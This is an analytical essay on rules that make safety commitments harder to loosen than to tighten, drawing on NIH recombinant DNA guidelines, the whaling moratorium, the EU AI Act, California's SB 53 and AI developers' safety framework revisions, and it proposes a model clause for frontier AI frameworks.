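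The NIH's advisory committee began work on a revision in January 1977. It held a workshop on the bacteria in June, published a draft in September and defended it at a public hearing in December. More expert meetings, a second draft, another hearing and 170 letters followed. The new guidelines took effect on January 2, 1979. Fredrickson writes that until then the old ones were "practically frozen" while the science advanced.

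The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. Another lawsuit tried to block an experiment designed to measure the risks. Blocking the experiment could have deprived both sides of evidence, but a judge refused to do so in March 1978.

Under the 1979 guidelines, the NIH had to publish any proposed amendment at least 30 days before the advisory committee discussed it in public, and the director then made the decision. The same procedure applied to tightening and loosening. But the guidelines favored loosening because, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, they also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should bear the burden of proof.

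With a procedure in place, the NIH made further changes much faster.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Exempted many experiments and reduced containment for others |
| January 1980 | Reduced containment for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies |
| November 1980 | Reduced containment for experiments with other host cells |
| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
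| April 1982 | Kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, with prior review of certain experiments |

The committee did not accept every proposal to loosen the guidelines. In April 1981 the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed making them voluntary and abolishing all penalties. A working group opposed making them voluntary. The committee then published a modified version of the voluntary plan alongside an alternative from the group's chair, Susan Gottesman, that kept the guidelines mandatory. In February 1982 it chose Gottesman's version by 17 votes to 3.

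### What a higher hurdle would have cost

A supermajority requirement would not have blocked the 1982 revision, because it passed with 17 of 20 votes, or 85%. The effect of an outside veto would have depended on who held it. Specialists in infectious disease might have approved the changes, while a group that had sued to stop all the research probably would not have.

In 1978, the top lawyer at the NIH's parent department, Health, Education, and Welfare, led a detailed outside review of the draft. Fredrickson estimated that this added only a few weeks, and thought it left opponents unable to complain that nobody had consulted the public. The department also took over the appointment of committee members and added 14 people, including six who were not biologists. The lack of a procedure seems to have delayed researchers more than the outside review did. If each of the four later revisions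 had also taken two years, the last would have come in 1987 instead of 1982.

The relaxations appear to have been safe. The National Library of Medicine reports that three decades of recombinant DNA research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic germ. This doesn't show that the procedure would have stopped a dangerous relaxation, since the NIH both funded the research and made the final decision. But the NIH loosened the rules in steps, and concentrated first on the strain researchers used most and knew best.

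Scientists may have accepted strict rules more easily because they expected to be able to relax them later. Many wanted the NIH to issue guidelines but lobbied hard against the twelve bills in Congress to regulate the research by law, none of which passed. However, some bills also carried heavy penalties, so the scientists' opposition does not show how much they cared about being able to change the rules.

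### A ban that needs no renewal

Commercial whalers killed about 2.9 million whales in the 20th century, including nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s. Under a 1946 treaty, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits in a document called the Schedule. The treaty, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), requires any change to the Schedule to be "based on scientific findings" and approved by three quarters of the members voting.

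In July 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions. They needed 24 of the 32 votes cast. The IWC's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) sets commercial catch limits at zero for the 1986 season "and thereafter". It also says the IWC will assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and "consider modification".

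The voting rule is the same for tightening and loosening, so the words "and thereafter" are what make the catch limits hard to loosen. Raising a catch limit and creating a new whale sanctuary each take three quarters of the votes, and proposals of both kinds have failed.

| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Zero commercial catch limits | 25 | 7 | 24 |
| 2002 | New limits for native peoples' bowhead whale hunt | 32 | 11 | 33 |
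| 2018 | South Atlantic sanctuary | 39 | 25 | 48 |
| 2018 | Japan's plan to allow commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 51 |
| 2024 | South Atlantic sanctuary | 40 | 14 | 41 |

If the moratorium had needed renewal in 2018, its 41 supporters would have been ten votes short. The existing rule remained because neither side had enough votes to change it, as on the seven-member board that could not undo its response to a scare.

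A default of zero can also stop hunting that most members support. Catch limits for subsistence hunting by native peoples used to expire after a few years. In May 2002 members failed by one vote to set new limits for bowhead whales, although the IWC's Scientific Committee had agreed that the stock could sustain the hunt. The International Whaling Commission (2002) reported that some opponents said Japan should get whales for four coastal villages too. Members agreed on new limits that October, but a minority had been able to use the hunt as leverage.

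In 2018 the IWC changed this default by 58 votes to 7. From 2026, subsistence limits continue for another six years if the Scientific Committee advises that they will not harm the stock, the country concerned has not asked for a change, and the IWC confirms that the hunt is continuing as before. When these conditions are met, native hunters no longer need a new three-quarters vote to renew their limits.

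### Why the review did not lead to a decision

After 1982 the Scientific Committee spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating safe commercial catches. The IWC endorsed it in 1994 but would not use it until members agreed on how to inspect whaling and enforce the limits. They argued over how to verify catches, who would pay and what data to collect on animal welfare. In 2007 they acknowledged that the talks had reached an impasse, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018).

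It was reasonable to want reliable inspection, since a safe catch limit doesn't protect whales if whalers exceed it. But the 1982 text required members only to consider a change, and did not specify what evidence or inspection would be enough. Some governments also opposed commercial whaling regardless of how many whales there were, so no scientific finding could have won their votes.

The moratorium did not always need the three-quarters rule to survive. In 2005 a proposal to end it lost 29 to 23 (CBS News, *Commercial Whaling Ban Upheld*), so it would also have failed under simple majority rule. A year later the members voted 33 to 32 for a non-binding resolution calling the ban "no longer necessary" (Herro, *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*). The three-quarters rule may have kept the ban in place that year, though some governments might have voted differently if the vote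 had been binding.

Japan tried again in September 2018. It proposed a new committee to recommend catch limits for stocks that the Scientific Committee considered healthy, and wanted future changes to the Schedule to need only a simple majority. Liberia supported the plan, complaining of "blind adherence" to a ban that was supposed to be temporary. New Zealand answered that the IWC was not failing to set catch limits, because zero is a limit. India suggested a two-thirds majority as a compromise. The plan lost by 41 votes to 27, with two abstentions, so it would have failed even with a simple majority rule. Japan said it would reconsider its membership, and it left the following year.

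### Objections, permits and exit

The treaty gave governments ways to continue whaling without changing the moratorium. A government that objects to a change within a set period, normally 90 days, does not have to follow it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections, but Norway did not. It kills more than 500 minke whales a year, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group.

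A government can also permit its own citizens to kill whales for scientific research, in whatever numbers it thinks fit. Japan used such permits for a large whaling program in the Antarctic. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the program's scientific aims did not justify the number of whales killed. Japan announced a new Antarctic program the next year. Exemptions that parties grant themselves provide far less protection than the ozone treaty's exemptions, which need other countries' approval.

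Iceland had not objected to the moratorium in time, so it sought an exemption another way. It left the IWC in 1992 and later applied to return with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept the ban. The members first admitted it only as an observer, but in October 2002 they voted 19 to 18 to accept it as a full member with its reservation. Changing the ban for everyone would have taken three quarters of the votes. Sweden had voted in favor of admitting Iceland and soon called this an "unfortunate mistake", according to Down To Earth's *On thin ice* (2002). Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

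Japan has not rejoined the IWC. It has ended its Antarctic hunts and now hunts commercially in its own coastal waters. Without Japan's vote, the remaining whaling countries would find it harder to overturn the moratorium. In 2024 the members backed the moratorium by 37 votes to 12 in a resolution that also responded to a "recent and significant expansion" of Japan's whaling (Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*).

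### Whether the moratorium worked

Conservationists credit the moratorium with saving the great whales from extinction. The humpback population of eastern Australia fell to about 150 in the 1960s and has recovered to some 50,000, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). Whales reproduce slowly, so they could take decades to recover from overhunting, which is a good reason to make catch limits hard to raise.

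The moratorium was not the only cause of this recovery, however. Australia closed its last whaling station in 1978, eight years before the ban took effect. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) notes that commercial whaling was already declining by the 1970s because whales had become scarce and consumers' tastes had changed. Still, only Japan, Norway and Iceland have hunted whales commercially since the late 1980s. The moratorium probably discouraged other countries from starting again as whale numbers recovered.

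Supporters of whaling argue that the ban broke a bargain. The 1946 treaty aims to conserve whales so that the whaling industry can develop in an orderly way, and the members said they would review the zero limits. At the IWC's meeting in September 2026, Norway's chief delegate, Petter Meier, said that the commission's work since 1982 had been an example of how not to run an international organization. In this view, a permanent ban leaves whaling countries little reason to stay and accept common limits.

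The history gives this argument some support. Japan left after its proposal failed, and the IWC no longer controls its catch. But Japan had already killed many whales under its research permits while it was a member, so membership had not guaranteed restraint. Most members still prefer the ban. According to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026), a resolution that could have opened a path back to commercial whaling did not reach a vote at the 2026 meeting. The proposed South Atlantic sanctuary also failed again.

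### Lessons for AI commitments

A review date is useful only if someone can act on the result. The NIH's advisory committee could recommend a change at a public meeting, and the director could adopt it within months. The IWC set a deadline for considering a change but had no realistic way to agree on one. An AI developer could have the same problem if it promised to review a safeguard every year but needed consent to change it from an outside body that opposed loosening in principle.

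Letting the safeguard expire at the review would be risky too, because a minority could then end it by refusing to renew it. The IWC's rule for subsistence hunting suggests a compromise in which the parties decide in advance who will judge the evidence, what question they must answer and what happens after each answer. For example, a safeguard could stay in force by default, but the vote needed to relax it could fall from three quarters to a simple majority if independent experts found it unnecessary. This works only if experts can reach a finding, as biologists could about a laboratory strain but Anthropic could not about the risk that led to its ASL-3 protections.

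Withdrawal from an agreement is a more serious problem for AI than for whaling. Japan's departure made the IWC's remaining members more united, and it took Japan's hunters out of the Antarctic. If the least cautious developer left a shared safety agreement, the others might likewise adopt strict rules more easily, but the public would still be exposed to risks from the one that left. Leaving a voluntary framework is also easier than leaving the IWC, which requires about six months' notice. An enforceable notice period would at least give customers, employees and governments time to respond.

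## AI laws and proposals that treat tightening and loosening differently

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains an asymmetric amendment rule that protects a list of AI uses rather than a developer's safety framework. The Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that employers use to select job applicants. Annex III lists these uses under eight headings, including employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the list without a new law, but it must meet stricter conditions to remove a use than to add one.

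### Adding and removing high-risk uses

Under Article 7(1), the Commission can add a use if it falls under one of the eight headings and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Under Article 7(3), it can remove a use only if that use no longer poses any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and if removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. The asymmetry is in these conditions, since the procedure is the same in both directions. The Commission adopts the change, and the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, then has three months to reject it. They can extend this period by another three months.

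Under these conditions, a use can be too risky to remove from the list but not risky enough to add. Suppose officials scored risks from 0 to 10, the mildest use on the list scored 5, and anything above 2 counted as significant. Officials could not add a new use that scored 4, but they would have to keep a listed use whose score fell to 4.

In one respect, the Act makes tightening harder than loosening. The Commission can remove a use from any heading but cannot create a new heading, so covering a new area requires a new law. The Montreal Protocol has the same limitation for new chemicals.

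Article 6 restricts changes to the Act's exemptions in a similar way. A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting job applications by date. The Commission may add grounds for exemption if it has concrete and reliable evidence that the list includes systems that pose no significant risk. It must delete a ground if such evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. Article 6(8) forbids any change to these grounds that would lower the overall level of protection.

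The word "overall" makes this test weaker than the one for nuclear emergency plans, which applies to each function separately. The Commission could accept slightly less protection for job applicants if it believed another change made up for the loss. It makes this judgment itself, although Parliament and the Council can object and a court can review the result.

The EU AI Act has no such safeguard against loosening the rule that matters most to developers of advanced models. Article 51, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models with such capabilities have extra safety duties. The Commission can change the figure to keep up with technology, and the article does not require a stronger justification for raising it than for lowering it. Raising it to 10²⁶ would remove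 the presumption for models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

### The legislature changes its own timetable

The locks in Articles 6 and 7 bind the Commission but not the legislature. In 2026 Parliament and the Council amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its position on June 16, after reaching agreement with the Council (European Parliament, 2026). The law came into force on July 27, six days before the duties for uses listed in Annex III were due to apply. The table shows some of the main changes. It is based on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

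| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Annex III list | Duties apply from August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery | Duties apply from August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2, 2026, under certain conditions |

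The first three changes loosened the Act and the fourth tightened it. All four went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, as the original Act had. The Commission could have taken hiring software off the high-risk list only by showing that the software no longer posed a significant risk, but the legislature delayed the high-risk duties for the same software by 16 months.

The law relaxed the duty to ensure staff knowledge, which had applied since February 2025, by adding that companies need not guarantee any specific level of knowledge. An online guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, concludes that the law rolled back nothing already in force. That is true of the high-risk duties, which had not yet begun, but not of the staff knowledge duty.

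The legislature had a practical reason for the delay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, as were the national bodies that would check compliance. The European standards organizations had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. If the Act's limits on loosening had also bound the legislature, companies would have had to meet the new duties without the standards meant to explain how. However, postponing a law whenever its standards are late gives companies that help write the standards little reason to hurry.

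Officials presented the Omnibus as a simplification that would not reduce the protection the Act sought to achieve. This may prove true of the final level of protection, but people who apply for jobs before December 2027 will have less protection than the original Act promised them. A reader who compared only the requirements would miss this loosening, just as they would miss the proposed delay to the American drinking-water limits.

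The law also changed the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. Systems used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency no longer qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The legislature considered the old definition unclear and too broad. Whether the change loosens the Act depends on how many systems the old definition would have covered but the new one excludes, which cannot be determined from the text alone.

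The Omnibus, in which Parliament and the Council loosened the Act, also put conditions on later loosening by the Commission. The Commission may now limit some duties for high-risk AI in certain regulated products, but only where other EU laws provide equal or greater protection and the limit does not reduce overall protection under the Act.

Some critics think the legislature loosened too little. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only bought time. On this view, a rule that made the Act hard to loosen would have protected a law that needed more fundamental changes.

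### Duties to explain a revision

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 imposes the same duty for tightening and loosening, so it has no asymmetric amendment rule. It has no waiting period either, because the 30 days come after the change. A developer could raise a capability threshold on June 1, apply the new threshold the next day and publish its reasons on July 1.

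The law also makes a developer liable for violating its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty makes written commitments more binding, but it also gives developers more reason to amend a commitment before breaking it, since an amendment requires only a published justification.

The same penalty could help enforce an asymmetric amendment rule that a developer adopted voluntarily. SB 53 requires each framework to describe how the developer revisits and updates it. If a developer wrote there that loosening the framework required an outsider's consent, loosening it without that consent could violate the framework and therefore the law. Like any asymmetric amendment rule, this one would also have to apply to its own repeal.

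A promise that appears only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may also fall outside the penalty, because the company has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. That framework promises a changelog with justifications, in words that closely follow SB 53, according to *Silent Revision*. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site where it published them, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

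The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must keep a changelog of how and why they updated their safety framework. They must also send each update within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. Updates do not need the Office's approval.

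Signatories must also assess their framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to believe that it has become inadequate or that they are not following it. A suspicion that the framework is too strict does not trigger an early assessment. Under the Code, a framework should be at least as good as the current state of the art, so a developer that fell well behind would have to improve. These provisions favor strictness, but a developer whose framework exceeds the state of the art can loosen it to that level by the same procedure it would use to tighten it.

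Neither set of rules requires a developer to list every change, and Zhu found that developers' explanations often leave changes out. SB 53 also does not define a "material modification". A company could give a good reason for its main revision and say nothing about a smaller one that weakened a safeguard. Regulators who receive both versions would have to compare them to find the loosening.

New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that New York, like California, requires developers to publish a safety framework. Requiring publication makes a framework easier to examine but no harder to loosen, because a developer can comply by publishing a weaker version.

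### A treaty with equal hurdles

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building an AI far more capable than people would probably lead to human extinction. A draft treaty published with it would restrict AI development worldwide. Under its revision clause, Article XIV, the agency that runs the treaty could change specific definitions and methods of implementation quickly, by a majority vote of its Executive Council. Changing the purpose of an article or the voting rules would require a slower, formal amendment.

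At least a third of the member countries would have to support considering an amendment, and all of them would have to accept it. If the Executive Council recommended an amendment, it would pass unless at least one member rejected it within 90 days. Silence would count as consent, as it does when the NRC fails to answer a nuclear operator within 60 days.

Each of the treaty's amendment procedures sets the same hurdle for tightening as for loosening, and which one applies depends on the part of the treaty being changed. The fast procedure would let the agency respond quickly if a new method made smaller training runs dangerous. But if a definition set the threshold of computing power above which the treaty restricted training, a majority could raise that threshold as easily as lower it. The council could then narrow what counted as dangerous training without changing the treaty's purpose of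 preventing it.

Unanimity protects the treaty's purposes against weakening, but it also makes them very hard to strengthen. A single country could stop the others from extending the treaty to a danger its drafters had not foreseen. The members would meet every three years to review it, but the clause does not give those meetings an easier way to amend it.

### Chips whose rules can only loosen

The proposal for AI chips with built-in rules illustrates an asymmetric rule in the opposite direction. *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie (2025) starts from a design in which several major governments must all sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a fixed time, such as three months, and the chip then locks unless its owner installs a new version. If the governments cannot agree on a new version, a majority of them can extend the current one. Every government can veto a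 new restriction, so the government most willing to take risks determines how strict the rules can become.

Letting chip owners refuse updates would be the simplest way to build a ratchet that only loosens, since owners would install only the updates that gave them more freedom. This would protect them from governments that might later add abusive rules, such as requiring chips to report back to the government.

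Aarne and Petrie consider this unreasonable in many cases. Such a ratchet would prevent governments from starting with permissive rules and adding restrictions if new evidence confirms a danger, which is often the better approach. They see a better case for a strict start after a major accident, because governments would then agree that advanced AI was dangerous but be very unsure how dangerous. Governments could ban every computing task above a moderate size and add exceptions for types of work they found to be safe.

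This strict start might be less disruptive than it seems, because almost all existing chips would lack the restrictions. Companies could first use the new chips in data centers that run only approved models. Research would move to the new chips later, after a pause in the development of advanced AI.

Such a ratchet affects which terms parties should want at the start. Countries have a reason to set a tariff ceiling high if they expect raising it later to be hard, and governments that can never add a restriction later have a reason to include every one they might need.

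Aarne and Petrie identify two problems that even a very strict start would not solve. Governments could not force owners to install a fix for a security flaw. They also could not lower the limit if better algorithms made tasks small enough to escape the original ban dangerous. If governments approved a type of work and later discovered that it was dangerous, they could not withdraw their approval, so each exception would need strong evidence.

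### The proposals of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed conditions on building more capable AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible American law with five parts. Two would slow development, and the others include mandatory risk assessments and outside testing.

One proposal is a delay before a company can use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Amodei calls this a "waiting period", although it delays the use of a model, not a change to a rule. The delay would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could "increase it substantially". Amodei does not mention a power to shorten it. If the final law let the agency lengthen the delay but not shorten it, this would be a true asymmetric amendment rule. Loosening would take an act of Congress, as with the efficiency standards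 for appliances.

The other proposal would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is an if-then commitment with the force of law, so a developer that shows the improvements and proceeds has followed the rule, not loosened it. The proposal would become an asymmetric amendment rule only if it also made the thresholds harder to raise than to lower. Amodei separately wants the government to be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions.

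*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports this power to block models. But Lifland thinks disputed judgments will be unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature, and would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Changes to such a limit would be easier to classify as tightening or loosening, because a lower number is stricter. But better algorithms would let companies do more research with the same computing power, so an unchanged limit would gradually restrict them less.

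Amodei also wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to set stricter rules in most areas. This is a one-way rule between levels of government, like the Montreal Protocol's rule that lets countries take stricter measures. It would make it easier to tighten rules within a state, but wouldn't affect how Congress could change the federal minimum. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that states must stay free to regulate advanced AI. Anthropic's policy paper is more restrictive and would let states regulate only issues outside the safety functions that a federal law covers.

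Anthropic has itself adopted a short version of the delay. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. The AI Futures Project estimates that doing this throughout a period of rapid AI progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a delay of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. It considers both estimates highly uncertain.

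The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's offer of a 14-day delay far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would follow once AI began to improve itself. Delaying each by 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Anthropic describes the delay as an experiment, and nothing in the announcement makes it harder to shorten than to extend.

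In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to require safeguards before each step up. The limits would be "evolving", so someone would have to raise them over time, and raising a limit on capability loosens it.

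The proposal could become an asymmetric amendment rule if companies had to prove that their safeguards were sufficient before raising a limit but could lower one without comparable proof. Its two principles set a condition for raising a limit but leave open who would judge the evidence and whether lowering a limit would be easier. If the companies judged the evidence together, each would need its competitors' consent to raise a limit, but they might all want to raise it for the same commercial reasons.

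OpenAI suggests measuring the limits by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Companies could then loosen a limit without changing its number by measuring perplexity on different text, much as a developer can loosen a threshold by switching to a harder test. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's statement, Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That would be fair if the companies could raise each limit whenever they reached it, but not if an independent judge could refuse.

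## Writing a one-way rule for capability thresholds and required safeguards

A developer could write an asymmetric amendment rule into its own safety framework in half a page, without a new law. The clause below is an illustration, and no developer has adopted it.

### A model clause

> 1. The safety officer may tighten this framework by a written decision, which takes effect when the company publishes it. A simple majority of the board may reverse the decision within 90 days. After that, paragraph 2 applies.
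> 2. The company may loosen this framework only if two thirds of all directors and the outside consent holder approve. It must publish a line-by-line comparison of the old and new texts, stating whether each change tightens or loosens the framework, and why. The change takes effect 90 days after publication.
> 3. A loosening does not apply to any model that the company began to assess under the old text.
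> 4. In an emergency, the chief executive may relax a provision for up to 14 days and must announce this within one day. Only the consent holder may extend the period. The company may not relax the same provision for more than 42 days in any year, whatever the reasons, including a competitor's conduct. This paragraph does not cover protections against the theft of model weights.
> 5. A change tightens this framework only if the new text permits nothing that the old text forbade. Any other substantive change, including a mixed or unclear one, counts as loosening. If the old text is ambiguous, its stricter reasonable reading applies. The consent holder settles disputes.
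> 6. Any change to this clause, and any decision to repeal or replace the framework, must follow paragraph 2.

Tightening takes only one person because a missing safeguard usually does more harm than an unnecessary one. The 90-day window lets the board undo an officer's hasty decision, but the board could also use it to drop a useful safeguard under pressure just before a release.

Two thirds of a nine-member board is six votes, the same number the vote-margin formula gave when an unsafe loosening was ten times as bad as refusing a safe one. The outsider's consent matters more than the exact number of votes, because directors of the same company tend to make the same mistakes.

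Under paragraph 3 of the model clause, an AI model being assessed when the framework is loosened must still meet the old text, so Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the original version of its security standard. A simpler version would ban all loosening while the company is assessing any model, but a company that always has some model under test could then never correct a requirement that was too strict.

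Paragraph 4 sets a yearly limit because officials can renew a short exemption repeatedly, as the EPA did with its fuel waivers, or replace one kind of exemption with another, as happened with American tariffs. Paragraph 6 covers changes in both directions because the safety officer could otherwise "tighten" the clause overnight by requiring a unanimous vote, which would let a single director block every correction.

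The 90-day wait would change how often developers revise their frameworks. Anthropic published its last four versions 37, 27, 27 and 43 days after the previous ones. At that pace, a loosening announced in one version would not yet be in effect when the next came out, so the company would probably group its loosenings into a few revisions a year.

### Deciding which way a change goes

The direction test in paragraph 5 compares what the company may do under each text. If P is the set of actions that a text permits, a change is a tightening when

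P(new) ⊂ P(old)

A change is a tightening if the company loses at least one option and gains none. If the company gains any option, the change is a loosening, even if it loses others. The definition also covers duties, because a duty to publish a report removes the option of keeping it secret.

The developer in the earlier example, which lowers a threshold from 60% to 40% but also weakens the safeguard, would be loosening its framework. It can split the proposal so that the lower threshold takes effect at once, while the weaker safeguard goes to the board and the consent holder.

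A loosening can occur in any of six parts of a commitment.

| Part | A change is a loosening if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold level | A model that crossed the old threshold would not cross the new one | Raising the required test score |
| Definition | The wording leaves out a case it used to cover, or loses a number that fixed its meaning | Dropping "2x" from "accelerating (e.g. 2x)" |
| Evaluation method | The same model could appear less dangerous | Giving the model one attempt at a task instead of ten |
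| Scope | Some models, uses or people fall outside the rule | Exempting models derived from an earlier one |
| Safeguard strength | The company may provide less protection, or "will" becomes "may" | Making updates to a safety analysis optional |
| Exceptions | The company may depart from the rule in more cases | Allowing weaker safeguards if a rival has weaker ones |

Changes to the evaluation method are easy to overlook. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. In ten independent attempts, it would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. A developer with a 50% threshold would classify the model as dangerous if the test allowed ten attempts, but as safe if the test allowed one. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers.

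Moving a commitment to a document that the clause does not protect also loosens it. When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, it moved its promises about security audits into a separate compliance document. *Silent Revision* found that the company never connected the promises to that document in its explanation.

### Anthropic's revisions of 2026

Anthropic's most contested threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Either of two conditions meets it. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI progress runs at twice its normal pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

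Version 3.0 had described the acceleration as compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. In April 2026, version 3.1 specified the pace of progress, and Anthropic said this did not significantly change the policy's substance.

The two readings can give different answers. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If AI doubled researchers' productivity, and this raised algorithmic efficiency ninefold while computing power still tripled, the total gain would be only 27-fold. Under the model clause, the April revision would count as a loosening, because the starting point is the stricter reading of an ambiguous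 text.

Version 3.4 changed the same threshold again in July, to exclude cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed from 10 points a year to 5 without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 10. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic intends the threshold as a sign of rapid self-improvement, and it excluded this case because a steady trend might simply continue. That reason is coherent, but the change is still a loosening if a reader could reasonably have thought the old text covered the case.

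The July update made five changes in all. Under the model clause, only one of them could clearly have taken effect at once.

| Change in version 3.4 | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The research threshold excludes steady or slowing progress | Loosening | Some cases may no longer count |
| At least 200 employees must see complete risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Loosening | Anthropic may show them to fewer people |
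| A report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Loosening | It can leave out recent models |
| Anthropic must disclose that it has removed material from a public report | Tightening | The duty is new |
| Different outside reviewers may each review part of a report | Loosening, unless the old text already allowed it | No single reviewer has to see everything |

The change to staff access affects more than internal openness, because Anthropic relies on employees who have read the complete report to object if the public version leaves out something important. Two hundred people can still compare the versions, but that is fewer than before the change.

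Some of the other changes are minor, and a 90-day wait for each would be excessive. The clause could let the consent holder waive the vote and the wait for harmless changes, as long as the published comparison still lists them. Version 3.2 would not have needed a waiver, because it only tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

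The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is harder to judge. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has since rewritten the whole policy and, in version 3.3 of May 2026, revised this threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". That phrase doesn't indicate whether the revision made the threshold tighter or looser.

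The current text covers a model that could give a well-funded team what it would otherwise need one of the world's few hundred leading specialists to provide. A team with a few million dollars could qualify, so the text extends to less powerful users than the 2025 version did. But it would not cover a model that substantially helps a state program without being able to replace such a specialist, and it no longer mentions radiological or nuclear weapons. Because the changes since 2025 broaden the threshold in some ways and narrow it in others, the model clause would count them together as loosening. Anthropic could still make the broader coverage take effect at once by proposing it separately.

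### DeepMind's missing number and OpenAI's footnote

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research once described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In version 3.0 of its framework, the wording is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, according to *Silent Revision*.

Suppose an index of AI ability rose by 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024. Under the old text, 20 points a year was a natural threshold. The threshold might now be lower if "historical rates" includes slower years before 2020, or higher if it includes a faster 2025. Without the "2x", DeepMind could also argue that a tripling of the rate was not "substantial".

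Zhu counted this change as a weakening, although "e.g. 2x" was arguably only an example and Zhu's rules normally disregard changes to examples. It was the only figure for the size of the acceleration, and DeepMind also removed the dates of the baseline. It is unclear whether the change tightens or loosens the threshold, so the model clause would treat it as loosening. DeepMind could avoid the delay by keeping a number.

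In a footnote to its April 2025 framework, OpenAI says that a model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if it was derived from one that did not reach the "High" threshold. This applies to models that OpenAI makes by distillation (training a model to imitate another), fine-tuning (further training) or quantization (storing the weights less precisely). Zhu classed the footnote as a weakening that OpenAI's changelog does not mention.

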